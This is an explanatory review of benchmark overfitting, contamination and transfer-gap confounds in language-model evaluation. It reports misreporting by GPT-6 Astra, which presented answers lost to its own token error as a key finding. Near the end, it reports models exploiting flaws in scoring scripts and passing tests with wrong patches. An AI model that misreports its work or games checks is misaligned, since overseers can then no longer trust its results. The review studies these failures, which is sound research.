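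In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to how the new images were selected, showing that even a careful copy of a benchmark can make the original scores look far more inflated than they are. To match the difficulty of the two sets, Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each image fitted its label. With only a few answers per image, some hard images looked easier than they were, so the new set came out harder than planned. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

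The best-known retest of language models is GSM1k. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and those of the French company Mistral, lost points at nearly every size, while the leading models lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation, but this tendency explained only about a third of the variation. Phi models learned largely from synthetic text, which may have inflated their scores, as benchmark-like synthetic data did in experiments by Thankaraj and colleagues.

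Annual competitions supply new test questions, so researchers don't have to write their own. MathArena, a 2025 project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models on new maths competitions soon after they take place. It found strong signs that models had been trained on questions from the 2024 AIME, but the best models also did well on competitions that were too recent to be in their training data. In 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two coding agents on modified versions of familiar tasks. Their scores fell by 13 and 16 points, though the modified tasks may have been harder.

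An easier method is to divide an existing test by how familiar its questions are. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for HumanEval and MBPP. Performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the pretraining data. These differences are much larger than those in the retests, probably because common programming exercises are easier as well as more familiar. Using new questions that match the old ones in difficulty avoids this problem.

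### Whether some developers lose more on private tests

Results on GSM1k suggest that overfitting varies between developers, but the models tested on it date from 2024 or earlier, and there is little newer evidence. Scale AI, which built GSM1k, also built SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and took some of its tasks from companies' private code. When the benchmark came out in 2025, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The private set has only 276 tasks, so the difference between the two drops could easily be noise. Both models may also have scored lower only because the companies' code was harder to work with.

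The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index of model ability. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, the firm raised the share of hidden test material in the index from 20% to 45% in 2026 to discourage memorisation. It made the change over three versions of the index within about a week. Over those versions, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 and that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 61 to 53.

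Fable's larger drop may be due to overfitting to public questions, but the firm's changes to the tests could also explain it. The firm removed GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark that models had largely solved, and added tests of terminal work and workflow automation, where Astra is stronger. The index could have moved in the same way even if neither company had trained towards any public test.

Neither of the two sets of tests below shows whether open-weight models (those anyone can download) depend more on benchmark-like training than closed models, as people often suspect. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of open-source models in particular. The contamination tests it describes covered three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three had memorised some of the answers. Thankaraj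 and colleagues' audit covered 46 open-weight models and no closed ones.

### From ImageNet to other image tasks

In 2019, Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested whether better ImageNet models also do better on other image tasks, which can't be learned from a retest on new questions of the same kind. They adapted 16 networks to each of 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

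In the same study, some regularisation methods that raised ImageNet accuracy made the fixed features less useful for other datasets. This is better evidence about tuning for the benchmark than the high correlations are, because the researchers could compare networks of the same design trained with and without these methods.

Most of the 12 datasets were collections of ordinary photographs, much like ImageNet. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. They tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%. On several of the datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably do better. About a decade of competition on ImageNet had therefore produced models that were better at many similar tasks, but the gains were unreliable on images from a different kind of source.

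### How many abilities the scores measure

Language models take dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can also ask whether the scores move together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model's ability with a single number. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply the score rises with capability. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, with σ(0) equal to 0.5, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with an α of 3, a year's progress would raise a best score of 50% to about 84%.

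Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

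The combined capability number also predicted a different kind of measure, the evaluation group METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, which is how long the software tasks it can complete would take a person. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The combined number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than assuming the average for every model, even though that benchmark tests software work. This could be because developers heavily targeted the benchmark or because the comparison included few models.

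Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the main weights were similar (0.19 to 0.30), so the component looks like a general ability to do well on tests.

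The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as typical of Claude models. Five Claude models scored highest on it and five OpenAI models scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

Half the variation is a lot for one component, but a general factor is likely in these data because a model from late 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, whatever caused the improvement. Epoch also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the factor look stronger. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and size, and the common factor would probably be weaker among them.

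Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers must pay for every gain on every benchmark. Scores still rise together because developers have the money and the motive to train all of these abilities.

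The transfer ratio for benchmark-targeted training would be high in the deep world and close to zero in the contingent one. Epoch thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. The controlled experiments suggest that transfer is somewhere in between. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on maths with reinforcement learning had a transfer ratio of about a third. Sarangi and Salam's models improved a lot on three theory-of-mind tests and hardly at all on a fourth.

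Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

### Benchmark scores and Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested models on work that its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The staff list what they would require of a colleague's work and score each model by the share of these requirements it meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

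Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

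Both companies released new versions in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. However, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models she tested reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

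In October, OpenAI's best model was GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on the index. GPT-6.2 scored about five points higher, but its average on Epoch's work was no better. Over the same period, the score of Anthropic's best model on that work rose by 17 points. We would expect this if OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 towards benchmarks and Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 more broadly, but neither company has disclosed enough to check, and there are other explanations.

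The index combines many abilities into a single number, so two models can have equal totals and still differ greatly at the kind of work Epoch does. The test is also small, with five categories of task in October, so one or two badly handled tasks could move the average a lot.

On GDPx, another work test, the models rank in the opposite order. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they found it weak at software engineering. Its lead on a new set of professional tasks would be surprising if its index score merely reflected preparation for tests. More likely, the two models are good at different kinds of work.

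Many users also prefer Fable. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports mostly negative feedback about GPT-6.2 Astra and says the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Training a model to do that would be a form of targeting, and it might not help on Epoch's tasks, which staff graded by hand. However, user feedback can't show how OpenAI trained the model.

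The finding that no model met the employee standard also depends on how Epoch chose its tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch drops each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. The difference between the two models is more informative than the fact that both failed.

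### Tuning for the Arena leaderboard

Documented tuning for a leaderboard is clearer evidence of intent. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and lets them vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points.

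This is the best-of-many selection described in the theory section. If scores are normally distributed, a 100-point gain from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. A company whose versions were more alike would gain less. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the real Arena in which submitting several copies of even the same model gave an advantage. That gain is entirely luck and would disappear in a new round of votes. When the versions differ, the winner should keep part of its lead.

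Arena also collected more votes on the large companies' closed models and removed fewer of those models. This gave the companies more data about what users ask and which answers they prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes from these findings that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users and give little information about how models perform on long, consequential tasks.

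Llama 4 is the best-known example. In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had customised for conversation, not the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

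Here the developer's aim is known and the two versions belong to the same family, so targeting is a much more convincing explanation than in most comparisons of released models. We don't know whether the tuning weakened the model's other abilities, because Meta did not release the experimental version and outsiders could not compare the two on coding or maths. Even if it did no such harm, the case shows a problem for customers, since a high leaderboard score may not describe the model they get.

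### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Models can also learn a benchmark's answers without anyone intending it. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed.

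OpenAI's engineers examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

These percentages amount to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were within three points of that, so even large improvements might barely have raised their scores. This explains much of the slowdown without assuming any contamination.

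Contamination would instead raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the benchmark. On one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

To look more widely for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official solutions, so a separate AI judge checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced some of the original repairs or descriptions, and Gemini gave exact details of one repair from little more than the problem's identification number. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in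 their training data, but it doesn't estimate how much this raised each model's total score.

None of this shows that developers trained models on SWE-bench to raise their scores. The benchmark's tasks come from popular open-source projects, so broad training on public code would include many of the solutions anyway. Knowledge from broad training can inflate a model's score and also make the model better at real work, since a model that knows the history of Django is more useful to people who use Django.

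OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4%, and a separate review by software engineers flagged 34.1%.

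Some of these flaws make tasks easier. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that could accept an incomplete solution. Another 25% or so have flaws that should make correct work fail or point the model in the wrong direction. If no model could pass those tasks, the maximum score would be about 75%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite such flaws. It may have inferred the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or memorized the original solutions.

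According to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about memorisation, and Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each SWE-Bench Pro task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

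### Why abilities are uneven

Ilya Sutskever was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a coding model might fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second. He suggested two possible explanations. One, which doesn't depend on contamination, is that developers take inspiration from evaluations when they choose training tasks. The other is that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused.

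Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks models are more like the first. On this view, models' scores are real achievements, but they are weaker evidence of general ability than the same scores would be for a person. A researcher could test this by checking whether models do worse than their general level on tasks they weren't trained for. That requires knowing what the models were trained on, which is the same obstacle that Epoch encountered.

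The opposing view is that benchmark scores have risen along with performance on many other tasks. The Remote Labor Index is good evidence for this because it uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the model's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was new. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

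Such a large improvement on such varied work would be hard to explain if developers had only learned to raise scores on standard tests. Some of it came from better agent software, since the newer models had stronger tools. But 15.8% is still low for models that score close to the maximum on many benchmarks. Benchmark scores can show fairly well whether models are improving and still greatly overstate how much of a job a model can do.

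That overstatement could also arise because benchmark tasks are tidy, as Lee described. Models would probably score higher on tidy tasks than on messy ones even if no developer had trained for benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the overstatement to the use of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that models handle much shorter tasks at work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply.

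Sutskever's explanation and Naam's both predict high scores alongside disappointing work, so finding both in a released model doesn't show which explanation is right. A difference between two models is somewhat better evidence, because the benchmark is equally tidy for both. But the models may still have different strengths, or have had different amounts of practice with the test's format. Two studies, of 53 and 61 models, tried to remove the difference in practice by giving every model the same preparation before testing it.

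## Confounds that can create or hide a transfer gap

A transfer gap depends on four scores, and a confound is anything other than ability that changes one of them. A confound can create a gap even when ability transferred fully, or hide a real one.

### Unequal preparation

A model can do badly on a test because it has had little practice with that kind of question, even if it has learned the material. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this practice "training on the test task". A model can get it without seeing any of the test's own questions, for example by practising for MMLU on other multiple-choice exams.

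They tested 53 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to describe adding instructions and question-answer pairs to pretraining data, and fitted this formula to the scores:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the compute below which models only guess, and α is how quickly scores rise above that level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

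The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K, neither distinguishable from zero. The team also recreated the lead by fine-tuning a random half of the older models on this material, which put that half ahead of the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Giving all the older models further practice removed the difference.

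The GSM8K result could also mean that working through 600,000 maths problems taught the older models maths they didn't know, in which case the newer models' lead was real ability. The evidence on multiple-choice tests is stronger because part of it involves no extra training. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. Newer and older models did equally well on that version. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. In the 2025 version of the study, they also removed the options from MMLU, and the newer models' lead there shrank to less than a point. The newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions, and they may not have known more.

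Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training data, and the benchmarks then ranked the models more similarly. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 87% of the time, up from 76%. The first principal component, the common factor that Epoch AI also looked for, accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, up from 69%.

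For base models, the rankings after fine-tuning agreed well (0.77) with how well the models had predicted ordinary text before it. Much of the order therefore existed before fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning produced this agreement by overwriting the differences between models. Part of the order comes from size, since the largest models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as fine-tuning failing to help over a fifth of the models, which left the benchmarks where fine-tuning works best.

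A transfer gap can come from a difference in test preparation that brief training would remove. Narrow training prepares a model for one kind of question, which raises its benchmark score and widens the gap. A broad training mixture is more likely to include the outside test's format, which exaggerates the advantage of broad training. Training both models briefly on the same material to prepare for the outside test, as Hardt proposes for rankings, removes most of this difference. The scores then measure what Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a model's "potential" rather than its performance as released.

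How models are prepared before a test can also change the gap between them. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepare models by reinforcement learning, first on a single example with its answer and then on the test questions without theirs. In the second stage, the model is rewarded for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Before this preparation, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27 points on maths tests. Afterwards, the lead nearly vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, was an exception and stayed ahead.

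Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training models on half of a benchmark and testing them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. That check wouldn't reveal answers memorised in pretraining, because both halves would be equally familiar to the model. Memorisation is a serious possibility with this base model.

### What the base model had already seen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards give a model no information about which answers are right, so they shouldn't teach it any maths. In the first version of the paper, they also report a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers. These spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama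 3 or OLMo 2 models.

One explanation is that training can amplify useful habits a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its reasoning without running it, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed no problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. When the team trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

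Contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated word problems, which no model could have memorised. They trained a checkpoint from early in OLMo 2's midtraining on two fixed sets of answers with random rewards. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other. An earlier checkpoint, given the same answers and rewards, gained 0.6 and 2.9 points.

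These average gains are well below Qwen's 21.4 points. Random rewards probably bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably use, and on MATH-500 those include recalling the problems. The benchmark gain can therefore be much larger than what the model learned from training.

If pretraining covered the benchmark but not the outside test, the gap is exaggerated because only the benchmark score is inflated. If pretraining covered both, both scores rise and the result looks like transfer. This overlap is a particular worry for research on reinforcement learning, much of which uses Qwen models. Researchers can guard against it by using freshly generated problems and more than one model family. They can also train with random rewards to measure how much scores improve without any information about correct answers.

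Matching base models by score isn't enough of a control. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the synthetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. If a comparison of narrow and broad training started from two such models, it would mostly measure the difference between the starting points.

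### Which outside tests are chosen

Most studies of transfer use only a few outside tests, and choosing different ones could reverse the conclusion. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task.

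After training on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, where the two sentences in each pair share most of their words and guessing gives 50%. Testing only on MNLI would have suggested excellent transfer, while testing only on PAWS would have suggested none.

Larger models tended to do better on most of the tests, so across models, success on one outside test partly predicts success on another. The team wanted to know whether this still held after allowing for a model's size and its score on the training task. They compared checkpoints from the same model's training and predicted each outside score from the training-task score. They then checked whether checkpoints that did better than predicted on one outside test also did better than predicted on another.

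Boglioni and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relationship between the leftover scores on different outside tests. After training on MNLI, the correlation between the leftover scores on SNLI and PAWS was −0.88 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and +0.78 for SmolLM 3B. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, because many of the outside scores were close to 50%, where small changes mean little, and the OLMo model's SNLI score varied greatly between its three runs. Although the study covers only one kind of task, it gives good reason to distrust a claim about general transfer that rests on a single outside test.

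The choice of test tasks can bias the result in either direction. Tests hide a gap when they closely resemble the training tasks, as may have happened with the held-out puzzle environments in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. They exaggerate a gap when they happen to penalise something the training encouraged. Choosing several different task families before training starts, and reporting each one separately, makes the result depend less on any one choice.

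### Difficulty, floors and ceilings

Equal gains in ability can produce very different gains in score. Suppose a model's score follows an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues fitted to released models:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here, a is the model's ability and d is the test's difficulty. Training raises a from 0 to 1, and the improvement carries over fully to every test.

| Test | Difficulty | Before | After | Gain | Ratio |
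|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 23.1 | |
| New task, equally hard | 0 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| New task, much harder | 3 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 0.31 |
| New task, much easier | −3 | 95.3 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 0.13 |

Transfer is complete in every row, but it appears incomplete on the harder task, with a ratio of 0.31 and a gap of 16 points. It looks even worse on the easier task because the model had little room to improve there.

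The same curve can hide a transfer gap when the benchmark is nearly solved. Suppose training raises ability by 2 units on the benchmark but by only 0.5 on a new task. A benchmark score that starts at 88.1 rises 10.1 points to 98.2, while a new-task score that starts at 50.0 rises 12.2 points to 62.2. The new-task gain is 1.2 times the benchmark gain, although only a quarter of the ability improvement transferred.

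Using log-odds can correct for this. The log-odds of a score p, written as a fraction, are log(p / (1 − p)). Every test in the table rises by exactly 1 on this scale, but only because they all have the same curve, which real tests don't. Log-odds also can't make up for a test that provides too little information. With 200 questions, the rise from 4.7% to 11.9% is an improvement of 1.0 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.4. Dividing a gain by the starting score, as Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index does, tends to make results from low scores even less reliable.

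On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing. In the 2025 version of the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models needed about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs of pretraining to do better than guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed about 5.6 × 10^20, or 23 times less. Without practice, older models between those two amounts of pretraining all scored near the floor, so MMLU could not have detected differences in how well they transferred.

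Comparing narrow and broad training on the same outside test avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, but floor effects can still hide a transfer gap. If both models score near zero, broad training will appear to have no advantage even when it has a large one. TrueDetective had this weakness in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, where Olmo 3 scored close to chance. Outside tests are most informative when the base model scores near the middle of the range.

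### Answer format and instruction following

Scoring software usually looks for a model's answer in a particular place, so a model that learns to put its answer there can score higher without answering any better. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this contributes to the apparent transfer from maths training. Many maths benchmarks ask for the final answer in a box, using mathematical formatting. On one science question, the base model ended by stating in a sentence that the answer was B, while the version trained by reinforcement learning put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that checked only the box marked the base model wrong.

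Lyu compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained on maths with their base models on three multiple-choice tests outside maths. When answer-reading programs from public code repositories scored the responses, the maths-trained models gained an average of 22.5 points. A program that accepted any clearly stated answer, whether or not it was in a box, found a gain of only 4.0 points in the same responses, so 82% of the apparent transfer came from a change in answer format. The share was 77% when other language models read the responses, and 79% when the prompt asked for the answer in a box.

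This confound hides a transfer gap because it inflates scores on the outside tests but hardly affects the maths benchmarks, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers. But in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained another way, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu also applied some of the programs to benchmarks that the programs' own repositories don't use them for, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published results. It is still a reason to check any claim of transfer to multiple-choice exams for this confound, including those in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

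Format can also exaggerate a gap, as it did for the coding models that kept using their agent software's tags in other tasks. And it can inflate the benchmark gain itself. In an essay on seven popular papers about reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its base model had in a proper test. The post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

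Learning the answer format doesn't explain all of the improvement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also scored answers leniently, giving the model credit for correct answers in the wrong format. After training seemed to have stopped helping, 2,000 more steps raised this lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model learned the format first, then made a smaller gain in reasoning.

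Researchers can fix this without repeating the training by saving both models' outputs and scoring them again with a program that accepts any clearly stated answer. The program also has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the official ones.

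### Unequal data and compute

Narrow and broad training runs can differ in the quality of their examples as well as in breadth. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 reasoning examples from each of several public collections. Scores on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the collection, which is more than many of the differences researchers attribute to breadth. If the broad run has better examples, narrow training looks worse than it is, and if the narrow run has them, they can hide a real disadvantage of narrow training.

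A comparison of narrow and broad training cannot equalise the total amount of training, the number of passes through the data and the number of problems per domain all at once. Suppose a narrow dataset has 10,000 problems from one domain and a broad one has 10,000 from each of six. One pass through each dataset gives the broad model six times as much training, as in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. To match that amount, the narrow model must train on every problem six times, so any harm could come from repetition. Cutting the broad dataset to 10,000 problems instead leaves fewer than 1,700 per domain, which may be too few to learn from. A result that holds under two of these arrangements is much more convincing than one that holds under only one.

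*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that training a model on repeated solutions makes its reasoning break down when the model is trained further. A study that tested the model before that further training could miss the problem, which matters because developers usually train models further.

Studies that compare training methods can avoid these problems by using the same dataset for each method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) did this and, like Huan and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning preserved general abilities better than imitation. A comparison of narrow and broad data must vary the dataset, but it can keep the source of solutions, mix of difficulties and number of training steps the same.

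### Choosing the checkpoint by the benchmark

When developers keep the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, they partly select for luck. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 3 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, so the real excess is usually smaller. This excess still inflates the benchmark gain without improving transfer, which makes a small transfer gap appear even if there is no real one.

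Picking the best of several runs can have a much larger effect. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards, one set of 16 runs started from an accuracy of 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run reached 80.0%. Reporting only that run would show a gain of 66.5 points.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to which checkpoint will do well on other tasks. Boglioni and colleagues selected checkpoints by their scores on the training task. For a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model trained on SNLI, the selected checkpoints from three runs averaged 94.3% on SNLI (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 68.8% on another dataset, SciTail (standard deviation 13.3 points). A study with only one of those runs could have overestimated or underestimated transfer.

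Researchers can avoid the inflated score by choosing the checkpoint on one set of benchmark questions and reporting its score on another. To deal with erratic scores on outside tasks, they need to do several runs and report the average instead of the best. Fixing the number of training steps in advance also works, though it may stop one model too early and the other too late.

### Cheating on the test

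Training rewards any answer the scoring program accepts, including wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In another study, 13 leading models exploited weaknesses in the scoring scripts for tool-use tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Comparing two models on such a benchmark could therefore partly measure how often each one exploits flaws in the scoring.

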